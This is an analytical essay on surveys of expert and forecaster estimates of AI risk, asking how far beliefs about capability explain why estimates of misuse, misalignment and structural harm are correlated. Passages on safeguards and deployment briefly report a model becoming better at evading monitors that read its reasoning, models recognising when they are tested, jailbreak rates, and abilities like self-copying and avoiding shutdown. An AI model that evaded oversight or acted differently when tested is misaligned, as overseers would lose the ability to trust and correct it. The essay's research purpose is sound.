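Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth survey, or wave, of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about several harms. Many questions asked for an answer under each of the survey's scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

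The table shows the median expert's answers. An AI-related catastrophe is an event that AI directly causes and that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Question | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
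| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 1.2 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 1.4 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

The ratio between the two catastrophe risks falls after 2030, probably because AI that is only an assistant in 2030 might be much more than that by 2050.

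When the experts imagined rapid progress, they seem to have raised their estimates of AI risk but not of other risks. The median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% in the rapid scenario, which leaves about 5% for catastrophes unrelated to AI. In the slow scenario, the AI risk was 2% and made up 30% of the total, which implies a total of just under 7% and again leaves about 5% for everything else. This calculation is rough because medians don't combine exactly.

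The catastrophe question covers every way AI might directly cause mass death, so we can't tell from the answers whether the risks from misuse and misalignment each rise with capability. Cybercrime is closer to pure misuse, and the experts expect higher losses with more capable AI. Even if progress is slow, they expect losses to more than double from nearly $21 billion in 2025, and many cited deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages, which criminals can already use. They gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031 if progress is rapid.

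The experts' answers for the two scenarios already differ by $6 billion in the 2026 row, which is odd. The survey took place in the middle of that year, and the scenarios concern what AI will be able to do by 2030, so the systems available to criminals in 2026 should be much the same in both. Perhaps the experts took rapid progress by 2030 as evidence that AI was already advancing quickly in 2026, or that the world was changing in other ways that help criminals. Part of the gap in later years may have the same cause.

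Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained their catastrophe forecasts by the speed of progress, saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This differs from the claim that more capable systems are more dangerous. If speed matters most, someone who expects AI to surpass the best humans in 2060 after decades of steady improvement should be less worried than someone who expects the same systems in 2030. The rapid scenario combines high capability with fast progress, so we cannot tell from its figures how much of the risk comes from each.

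A median can also hide wide disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers who estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI gave a median of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. When the median rises from one scenario to another, many people's conditional risks rise, but some may stay the same or fall.

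### Structural harm

One argument that structural risk rises with capability is that people have more reason to hand work over to more capable AI. Few firms gain by adopting a system that does a job worse than a person and needs constant checking, and those that refuse lose nothing. If the system does the job as well as a person at a tenth of the cost, any firm that keeps its staff may lose customers to firms that don't. Every firm may then come to depend on the system, although no manager wanted that result. The same reasoning applies to armies and to the supervision of AI itself. Anthropic describes a "natural incentive" for people to watch a more capable model less closely, so supervision can weaken everywhere even if none of those people is reckless.

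Structural harms can also make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a catastrophe that grows out of several interacting AI harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power. If greater capability increases each harm a little, their interaction could increase the total by more than the sum of those increases. But disinformation doesn't require AI that can outperform the best humans, because mediocre text and images can do damage if enough people see them. Much of this risk could therefore exist even if AI progresses slowly, in which case it would rise less steeply with capability than misalignment risk does.

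The panel's question about democracy comes closest to measuring whether a risk rises with capability. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a forecast without specifying a scenario, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

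This is only weak evidence that the risk rises with capability. The institute compares the rapid scenario with a forecast that averages over all scenarios, and it compares a typical number of countries with the probability of an extreme number. A median of two authoritarian states is compatible with a substantial chance of four. The harm is also not purely structural, since a leader who uses AI to crush the opposition is misusing it. For structural risk, the argument about incentives is stronger evidence than the survey.

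### Risks that may fall or stay level

Some harms come from AI that isn't competent enough. *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability*, a short post whose writer admits low confidence, gives two reasons to expect little danger from them: people won't use an obviously incompetent system, and companies have far stronger financial reasons to improve competence than to improve alignment or governance. On this view, harm from incompetent AI should shrink as capability grows.

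That is right about the two ends of the range, but mistakes may do more harm in between. Harm from mistakes depends on how often a system is wrong, how many decisions people give it and how much each decision matters. For example, a system that is wrong 10% of the time and makes 100 decisions makes 10 mistakes. If its successor is wrong only 1% of the time, and people therefore trust it with 10,000 decisions, it makes 100. Total harm would rise until accuracy improved faster than use grew.

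Mistakes don't always become rarer with each new model. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model that says "I don't know" less often can seem more helpful while misleading more people.

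The panel took mistakes seriously as a source of harms smaller than a global catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts and forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the sources. Someone who expects AI's capabilities to be limited could reasonably agree with them, because a mediocre system in charge of a power grid is also dangerous.

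MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, counts discrimination and overreliance among the risks from AI, along with dangerous capabilities and systems that pursue unintended goals. Discrimination seems to depend more on what a system learned from its data and which decisions people let it make than on how capable it is. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had broadly the same results on user wellbeing, bias and integrity as Opus 5, a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If developers stop reducing bias while capability grows, the risk per decision stays level. Total harm could still rise if people let AI make more decisions.

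Overreliance could rise or fall as AI systems become more capable. People rely too heavily on a system when they trust it more than its accuracy justifies. A more accurate system deserves more trust, but it also makes fewer of the mistakes that remind people to be careful, so their trust could grow by more or less than it should.

These harms help test the defence. Beliefs about capability give people little reason to rate the risk of discrimination high. If the people most worried about misalignment are also the most worried about discrimination, something besides their capability forecasts is probably influencing their estimates.

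### Safeguards improve too

A critic can accept every mechanism above and still deny that conditional risk rises, by arguing that people also get better at preventing harm. There is evidence for this. Anthropic found that deliberate attempts to make its models help with harmful requests succeeded less than half as often against Mythos Preview as against its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, although they already succeeded very rarely against Opus 4.6.

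The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk supports the critic more strongly. The median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline, with safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), a ban on releasing the weights of the most advanced models, and compulsory screening of customers who order synthetic DNA or RNA. Someone confident that governments and companies will adopt all these measures should expect the risk of biological misuse to rise very little with capability.

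But the experts had evidently not assumed that these measures would be in place. Their 1.25% estimate already allowed for the precautions they expected, and it would have been near 0.4% if they had been sure of these measures. The panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress also allow for expected precautions. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some members expected early disasters to prompt protective rules. Even so, the median risk of catastrophe by 2050 was five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress.

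The Redwood guesses don't account for special precautions. If precautions removed the same fraction of the risk at every level of capability, the risk would be lower but would still rise by the same factor. If they removed none of the risk from AI that triples the speed of research, they would have to remove 99% of the risk from AI that does all of the research to make the two risks equal. If they removed half of the risk at the lower level, they would have to remove 99.5% at the higher one.

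Developers' own results in 2026 show no such acceleration, though alignment didn't improve with each release. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour. Opus 5.5 improved on long conversations about biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also found that, without the extra safeguards in its products, Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model it tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI reporting similarly mixed results. Its two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but OpenAI then adjusted their refusals because the models had become easier to jailbreak. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

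Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean developers are falling behind, because the problem gets harder and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If he is right, the tests understate the rise in risk. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), on the *International AI Safety Report* that Bengio chairs, likewise describes accelerating capabilities and mitigation that isn't keeping up. Anthropic concluded from Mythos Preview that a much more capable model with similar habits would probably be riskier, so it must speed up its work on precautions just to keep the risk low.

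Safeguards may still catch up despite this evidence, but anyone who expects them to has to explain why progress on safety will accelerate. Expecting risk to rise only requires assuming that present trends continue.

### Deployment may matter more

The other main objection is that harm depends much more on how people use AI than on how capable it is. Anthropic partly agrees. It considers serious harm from misaligned actions very unlikely if people review everything a model does, and more likely if models carry out important technical work with very little oversight, the way senior employees do.

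But if capable systems cause more harm only because people use them more widely and trust them more, capability still raises the risk through deployment, just as hot weather causes drownings by getting people into the water. The objection weakens the defence only if deployment depends largely on something else, such as regulation, cost or public attitudes.

Greater capability seems to have increased the deployment of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic and limited it outside. Staff used the model widely because it was so capable, often with more permissions and less human involvement than they had allowed earlier models. Anthropic restricted outside access to a small group of customers, and for that reason left harms from outside use out of its risk assessment. Some members of the institute's panel saw the decision to withhold the model as evidence that it had reached a dangerous level of capability.

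If governments and companies consistently restricted access to the most powerful models, but models of moderate ability were available to everyone, including criminals, misuse risk could be highest at moderate capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's published comparison is between slow and rapid progress, so it would not show a peak at the moderate level. Someone who believes in that peak and shifts probability from moderate to rapid progress should lower their estimate of misuse risk, even as they raise their estimate of misalignment risk.

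## Estimate how much of the bundling capability beliefs explain

Estimating how much of the bundling comes from capability beliefs requires knowing how strongly people's estimates of different AI risks correlate, both overall and among people who expect the same AI capability. The surveys that come closest each provide only part of this information.

### Opinions that go together

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Each respondent rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from objections that experts had raised in earlier interviews.

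Field then calculated correlations between the ratings. A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means they have no such relation, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls. In a diagram of the results, Field drew a line between two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. This threshold is fairly low, since at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

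The statements in the diagram form two groups. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

The diagram probably makes opinion look tidier than it is, because Field chose the statements with the strongest correlations. The threshold, as Field states it, also admits only positive correlations, and three of the statements express confidence while two express worry. The statements would therefore fall into two groups even if the experts were spread evenly from confident to worried. The diagram also includes a question about timelines, but the answers aren't capability forecasts, because Field asked experts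 when people *should* build AGI, not when they expected it.

"AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" comes closest to a statement of belief about capability. Respondents were divided on it, with 42% agreeing and an average rating of 2.98, almost exactly neutral. Field describes it as "highly correlated with other beliefs", as defenders of uniform estimates would predict, but it isn't among the five statements in the diagram. It also mixes a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 would disagree with it, but so would someone who expects AGI in 2070 and wants people to start preparing now.

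The averages for each profession loosely fit the capability explanation. Safety researchers were much less likely than academics to think AGI too far away (1.86 against 3.18), more likely to think that existing methods could produce it (3.57 against 2.40), and much less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated (1.57 against 3.27). But safety researchers have chosen to work on the dangers of AI, so their worry may have come before their beliefs about capability. All nine of their averages are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven safety researchers responded. Industry respondents don't fit the pattern, because they were slightly less likely than academics to think AGI too far away but more likely to think the risks overstated.

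A bigger problem is that none of the nine statements mentions misuse or structural harm. Field's survey shows that opinions about control and catastrophe go together, but not that estimates of different risks do. It also measures agreement rather than probability, so two people who both strongly agree that catastrophic risks are overstated might put them at 0.01% and 3%.

MIT's survey covers far more harms. Its 272 experts judged 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which experts usually revise their answers over several rounds after seeing a summary of the group's. They estimated the probability that each risk would lead to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against it. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. The definition of catastrophe was broad enough that a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic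 norms would each qualify. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, their averages still exceeded 5% for every risk and 10% for five of them, including power centralisation and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

These figures are averages for a whole panel, so although they look uniformly high, they can't show whether the same people gave the high answers each time. Suppose four experts estimate two risks. If two of them say 2% for both risks and the other two say 18% for both, the average for each risk is 10% and the estimates are perfectly correlated. If instead the experts who say 2% for one risk say 18% for the other, and vice versa, the averages are still 10% but the correlation is −1. A few people can also raise an average substantially. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9%.

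To measure bundling, a researcher would need each expert's 24 answers. MIT's summary gives results for the panel as a whole, and the data readers can explore are sorted by risk, industry and type of organisation, not by respondent. Even the individual answers would show only how much bundling there was, not what caused it, because MIT's two scenarios differ in the precautions people take and not in how capable AI becomes.

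### Separating disagreement about capability from disagreement about its effects

The most careful measurement of what drives disagreement concerns economic forecasts. Karger and colleagues used variance decomposition to divide the variation in their respondents' forecasts into parts with different causes. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is useful here because its parts add up exactly to the whole.

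The calculation has four steps. Each person had given a middle estimate for growth, a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. They gave one set of figures for their overall forecast and another for rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set to get a mean and a variance for both forecasts.

The researchers next worked out what each person must believe about growth if progress is *not* rapid. For example, someone who expects growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% under rapid progress, and who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, must expect about 2.4% otherwise, because 0.10 × 3.5 + 0.90 × 2.4 ≈ 2.5. They calculated the variance in a similar way. Sometimes it came out negative, which means that no set of beliefs could produce the person's answers, and they dropped those cases. They report dropping 11% to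 21% of economists' forecasts in the main text, depending on the question, but about 6% to 16% in the appendix. For growth in 2030, the appendix figures are 7% for economists and 38% for the public.

The researchers then pooled everyone's beliefs. In effect, they drew a scenario at random using the group's average probabilities, drew a person, giving more weight to those who thought that scenario likely, and drew a growth figure from that person's curve. The variance of these figures reflects both how unsure people are and how much they disagree.

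Finally, they split that variance into the four parts in the table, each given as a percentage of the total variance for growth in 2030. The AI experts were policy researchers and employees of AI companies, and the superforecasters had excellent forecasting records.

| Source of variation | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 75.5 |
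| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1 | 14.3 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| Each person's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last two rows together make up the difference between scenarios, about 5% of the economists' total. Nearly all of that 5% comes from individuals' own uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid, so it isn't a measure of disagreement about capability.

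The first and third rows don't matter for bundling because they measure each person's own uncertainty, and someone who is very unsure about a risk still gives a single estimate of it. Between the two kinds of disagreement, the economists' split is 16.1 to 0.3, so differing views about capability account for about 2% of their disagreement about growth. Karger and colleagues did the same comparison for unemployment, inequality, household income and the share of adults in the labour force, in 2030 and 2050. The figure was below 5% for every group and outcome.

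A less technical comparison gave a similar result. Economists who assigned rapid progress an above-median probability tended to forecast slightly higher growth, but their forecasts overlapped a great deal with those of the other economists.

The method doesn't automatically make disagreement about capability look small. Karger and colleagues applied it to an invented optimist, who gave rapid progress a 40% chance, and an invented sceptic, who gave it a 10% chance. Disagreement about capability made up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects only 3%.

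Disagreement about capability contributes a variance equal to the square of the gap between the scenarios' average growth rates, multiplied by the variance of the probabilities that people give to rapid progress. Both factors are larger in the invented case, where the gap is more than five percentage points. The published figures imply that the real economists' gap was only about one point, and their probabilities were close together. People who think a technology will change growth by one point can disagree about its arrival without disagreeing much about growth.

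### Objections to the economists' result

The calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one category, so it counts only disagreement about the *rapid* scenario as disagreement about capability. The economists disagreed much more about slow progress than about rapid progress, with the middle half giving slow progress probabilities from 17% to 60%. The calculation counts any effect of that disagreement on growth forecasts as disagreement about economics, in the second row of the table.

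A rough correction is possible. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, a gap of 0.6 points. If the probabilities economists gave to slow progress have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, that gap produces a variance of (0.3 × 0.6)², or about 0.03, which is roughly 1.5% of the total variance of 2.23. Moving that 1.5% from the second row to the fourth would raise the share for disagreement about capability from 0.3% to about 1.8%, still far below the 14.6% left for disagreement about effects.

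Other features of the survey may have made disagreement about capability look smaller. Showing respondents an earlier panel's probabilities may have drawn their forecasts together. The survey also displayed historical economic data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to it when they imagined rapid progress, which would have narrowed the gap between the scenarios. Respondents may also have pictured "rapid progress" differently, which would have looked like disagreement about its effects, though the researchers think this made little difference.

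They also admit that their sample and scenarios may leave out people with the most extreme views about capability. This matters when comparing their result with that of the economist Tom Cunningham, whose *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) found that published forecasts of AI's economic effects assume very different levels of capability. Two well-known academic forecasts put the gain at 0.06% and 1% a year, and both in effect assume that AI will not improve. In another forecast, which allows for AGI, output triples over 15 years. In a model from the research group Epoch, AI automates all work in 2034, by which time world output has grown tenfold.

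About two weeks later, Cunningham concluded in another post that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues quote this and present their result as evidence against it, but both could be right about the people they studied, because Cunningham was comparing economic models whose builders had chosen very different assumptions about capability, whereas most of the surveyed economists gave rapid progress a probability near 10%.

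The share that capability beliefs explain therefore depends on the group. If half the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain that it wouldn't happen, with everything else unchanged, disagreement about capability would rise from 0.3 to roughly 10 on the table's scale. That would be comparable to the 16.1 for disagreement about effects, though still smaller. Public arguments about AI risk probably fall between the economists' actual views and this hypothetical split, because the people who argue most loudly tend to hold stronger views about capability.

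All these outcomes are economic, and the economists' 2% can't be carried over to AI risk in either direction. Catastrophes differ from growth in two ways that have opposite effects. First, capability beliefs should matter more for catastrophes. The median economist's growth forecast rose less than twofold, from 2.0% under slow progress to 3.3% under rapid progress, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fivefold between a similar pair of scenarios. Second, people disagree much more about catastrophes at a fixed level of capability. Half of the economists put growth under rapid progress between 2.9% and 4.5%, while the middle half of the biology forecasters' answers about a man-made epidemic in 2028 spanned a 200-fold range.

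### The gap between worried and sceptical experts

For catastrophes, a rougher check is to compare the ratio limit with a real gap between people's estimates. The institute's panel gave median risks of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so two people who shared those conditional risks could differ at most fivefold in their overall estimates.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an experiment run in April and May 2023 with 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and tried to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

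The gap between the two medians is about 167-fold. Even if every sceptic were certain of slow progress and every worried participant were certain of rapid progress, a fivefold difference would leave a 33-fold gap. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, a factor of 5 covers 31% of the distance. Percentage points are less helpful because the result depends on which figure is adjusted. Multiplying the sceptics' figure by 5 closes 2% of the gap, while dividing the worried group's figure by 5 closes 80%.

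The institute asked both groups for the probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median was 90% and the worried group's was 88%, so the groups were far from certain of opposite scenarios. If this were the only capability question that mattered, the limit on what capability beliefs could explain would be much lower. The worried group gave a 12% chance that such AI would not arrive and the sceptics gave 10%, so the forecasts could explain at most a 1.2-fold difference in risk estimates. Since the worried group thought powerful AI slightly less likely, their capability forecast should have made their risk estimate slightly lower.

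A defender can reply that the danger comes from systems far beyond this threshold, and the groups did disagree about those systems. The institute found four main sources of disagreement, one of which was how long AI would take to far surpass humans in all relevant fields. The other three, which concern conditional risk, were how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would remain for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

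The groups' answers about the very long term also favour the defender. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Those outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in wellbeing. Much of the disagreement before 2100 may therefore be about timing, and capability forecasts are partly about timing.

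Disagreement about timing alone would have to be very large to explain the gap, though. Suppose that the worried group's 20% comes from an 80% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2100 and a 25% risk of catastrophe if it arrives. A sceptic who accepted the 25% would have to put the chance of such AI by 2100 at about 0.5% to reach an estimate of 0.12%. That is hard to reconcile with a 90% chance of AI that outperforms people in nearly every field. If the sceptic instead put the chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2100 at 10%, the capability forecasts would explain an 8-fold difference, leaving a 21-fold difference in the risk of catastrophe if such AI arrives.

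These probabilities are invented, and answers to the question about displacing humans can't replace them, because that question mixes capability with power. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether it would count as displacement if people deferred to AI advisers that faithfully served their interests, and thought the answer depended on matters mostly unrelated to how powerful AI is. Someone could also expect superhuman AI in 2060 but think humans would stay in charge of it for centuries.

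The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap. Forecasts of the near-term economy and of progress in many AI capabilities mattered little. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to shrink their gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. This is weak evidence against the capability explanation, because people who disagree about AI in 2060 may expect much the same from AI in 2030. The institute also notes that any single question likely to settle a large disagreement would probably have reduced it already.

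During the project, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. GPT-4 was a large advance in capability, yet these participants' estimates of conditional risk fell because they expected society to respond better.

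One weakness in comparing the fivefold limit with the 167-fold gap is that they concern different outcomes. The panel estimated the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, whereas the participants in the experiment estimated the chance of extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years. Conditional risk may well rise more steeply with capability for these worse outcomes, because weak AI could hardly cause them. Redwood's guesses about AI takeover, for instance, rise 100-fold with capability. A limit of 100 would cover most of the gap, but only for people at opposite extremes of belief about capability.

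The panel's ratio is probably also too low because its scenarios fix capability only up to 2030 and have no level for AI far beyond the best humans, which is the level the two groups disagreed about.

Finally, the limit applies to one person's conditional risks, but the panel's figures are medians. If three panelists gave risks of 0.1%, 2% and 8% for slow progress and 10%, 3% and 16%, respectively, for rapid progress, the medians would be 2% and 10%, a ratio of 5. But the panelists' own ratios would be 100, 1.5 and 2. The experiment has a different problem, because the institute chose participants who strongly disagreed. Capability beliefs may explain more or less of the disagreement among ordinary experts.

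### The data that would settle the share

A survey could directly measure how much of the bundling capability beliefs explain. It would ask each respondent for a capability forecast and for estimates of the risks from misuse, misalignment and structural harm, both overall and conditional on a given level of capability. The researcher would then calculate the correlations between the three risks twice, once using the overall estimates and once with capability held fixed.

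Invented answers from four people show what this can reveal. To keep the sums simple, all four think neither harm can happen unless progress is rapid.

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Misuse risk if rapid | Misalignment risk if rapid | Overall misuse risk | Overall misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| F | 10% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| G | 60% | 10% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
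| H | 60% | 20% | 10% | 12% | 6% |

E and F give low overall estimates for both risks, and G and H give high ones, so the overall estimates are bundled, with a correlation of about 0.5. But the estimates conditional on rapid progress have a correlation of −1, because everyone who thinks one harm is more likely under rapid progress thinks the other is less likely. Capability beliefs therefore explain all of the bundling here, and they also obscure the opposite pattern in the conditional estimates. If the conditional estimates had been as closely correlated as the overall ones, capability beliefs would have explained none of the bundling.

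Percentages are a poor scale for this calculation because a few people who answer 50% or more can determine the result. On a log-odds scale, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about the same as a move from 10% to 20%, and the correlation in the example rises to about 0.7. Some people will answer 0%, where the log-odds are undefined, so the researcher should also check the result using only people's rank order.

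Comparing conditional risks is the cleaner way to hold capability fixed, but it relies on people imagining the same system at each level. The alternative is a partial correlation, which uses the overall estimates and removes what capability forecasts can predict about each. Suppose that misuse and misalignment estimates have a correlation of 0.6 and that each has a correlation of 0.5 with the capability forecast. On its own, the forecast would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between them. The partial correlation is then

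(0.6 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47

so most of the bundling would remain. For capability forecasts to produce the whole 0.6 by themselves, they would have to account for about 60% of the variation in each risk estimate.

This helps in judging the shares that other studies report. If capability beliefs explained only 2% of the disagreement about each risk, as they did for economic growth, they could produce a correlation of at most about 0.02 between estimates of different risks. If they explained 31%, the largest share of the gap between the worried and sceptical groups that the panel's medians allow, they could produce a correlation of about 0.3.

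The researcher should also repeat the swap done with the optimist and the sceptic using group averages, giving everyone the average capability forecast in one test and the average conditional risks in another. If the bundling disappears in the first test and survives in the second, capability beliefs explain it. In practice, they will probably explain only part of it.

The sample would need to be much larger than Field's. A correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.2 with 100 respondents and about ±0.1 with 400. Telling a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.47 would call for several hundred respondents.

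The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may already have some of the data. Karger and colleagues report that 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public on the panel gave probabilities for the three scenarios in early 2026. A few months later, the panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. Matching each person's answers across the two surveys would show how much of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from capability forecasts. To measure bundling, the panel would have to estimate each harm separately, because the catastrophe question covers misuse and misalignment together.

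Some of the correlation left at a fixed level of capability could come from respondents having different ideas of "rapid progress". Those who imagine more capable AI will give higher conditional risks for all three harms, just as someone with a general dread of AI would. Asking about more levels, and describing each by specific tasks that AI can or can't do, would reduce this error. If respondents copied their overall estimates into every scenario, the original bundling would also remain in their conditional estimates.

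## Rule out other causes of uniform estimates

If estimates of different AI risks are still correlated among people who expect the same AI capability, something other than beliefs about capability must explain the correlation. Some of the other possible causes would justify rating every risk high. A cause justifies uniform estimates only if it is a belief about the world that, if true, would make each harm more likely. The belief that AI will soon outperform people meets this condition for most harms. A tendency to worry doesn't, because a forecaster's anxiety doesn't affect the chance of a catastrophe.

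### Confidence in institutions

A person's confidence in institutions is how well they expect governments, companies and international bodies to deal with danger. Someone who expects slow regulators, careless companies and hostile states has a reason to raise their estimates of all three AI risks. Poor screening of DNA orders helps attackers, rushed testing lets misaligned systems into use, and structural harm consists largely of failures to cooperate.

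Capability beliefs change the weights w(c) in the formula for a risk estimate, whereas confidence in institutions changes the conditional risks rᵢ(c). Suppose forecaster K has the same capability forecast as A, who thought slow progress most likely, but expects institutions to perform so badly that K doubles every conditional risk. K's estimates are 3.7% for misuse, 2.6% for misalignment and 14% for structural harm, all twice A's. They are still twice A's if both forecasters assume rapid progress, whereas A and B, who disagreed only about capability, had the same estimates under that assumption.

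Institutions matter more for some risks than for others. In the biology survey, specific precautions cut the median expert's estimate of epidemic risk by about two thirds. Someone certain that governments would adopt them and someone certain that they wouldn't could therefore give estimates for the same AI that differ at least threefold. Misalignment depends more on whether engineers can solve the problem at all, so good government may reduce that risk less.

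Someone who thinks institutions handle danger badly should also give high estimates for the risks from nuclear weapons and pandemics, because institutions manage those too. That belief gives no reason to expect more asteroid strikes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence that people differ in this way. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other sources, and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the two groups agreed on a good deal about AI progress. They disagreed more about whether regulators would intervene and how dangerous the progress would be.

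In the institute's later experiment, worried participants gave a 4% chance, and sceptics a 20% chance, that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely because of coordinated decisions or prohibitive costs. The two groups gave almost equal estimates that people would develop such AI, so subtracting these figures leaves about an 84% and a 70% chance that people would both develop it and deploy it widely. If only deployed systems can cause a catastrophe, this disagreement would make the worried group's risk estimate 1.2 times the sceptics', a tiny part of the gap between them.

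Confidence in institutions could explain more than that, because it also covers how well society would cope once the systems were in use, and the groups differed on that too. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient. That is also a belief about the world, and good evidence for it could justify low estimates across the board. Someone who holds such a belief for good reasons should be willing to revise it when institutions do better or worse than they expected, as three of the worried participants did when policymakers began to pay attention to AI.

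### Causes that do not justify uniform estimates

Some people rate almost every risk as larger than others do. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, calls this risk sensitivity. He found that the qualities the standard theory uses to explain why a hazard seems risky, such as being dreadful or new, accounted for only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk. A model that combined risk sensitivity with people's attitude to the hazard and their specific fear of it accounted for 30% to 40%.

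If risk sensitivity caused people to bundle AI risks, those with the highest estimates of misuse and misalignment would also give high estimates for volcanic eruptions and plane crashes. But studies of risk perception mostly have people rate risks on short scales, and trained forecasters who give probabilities may be less prone to the effect.

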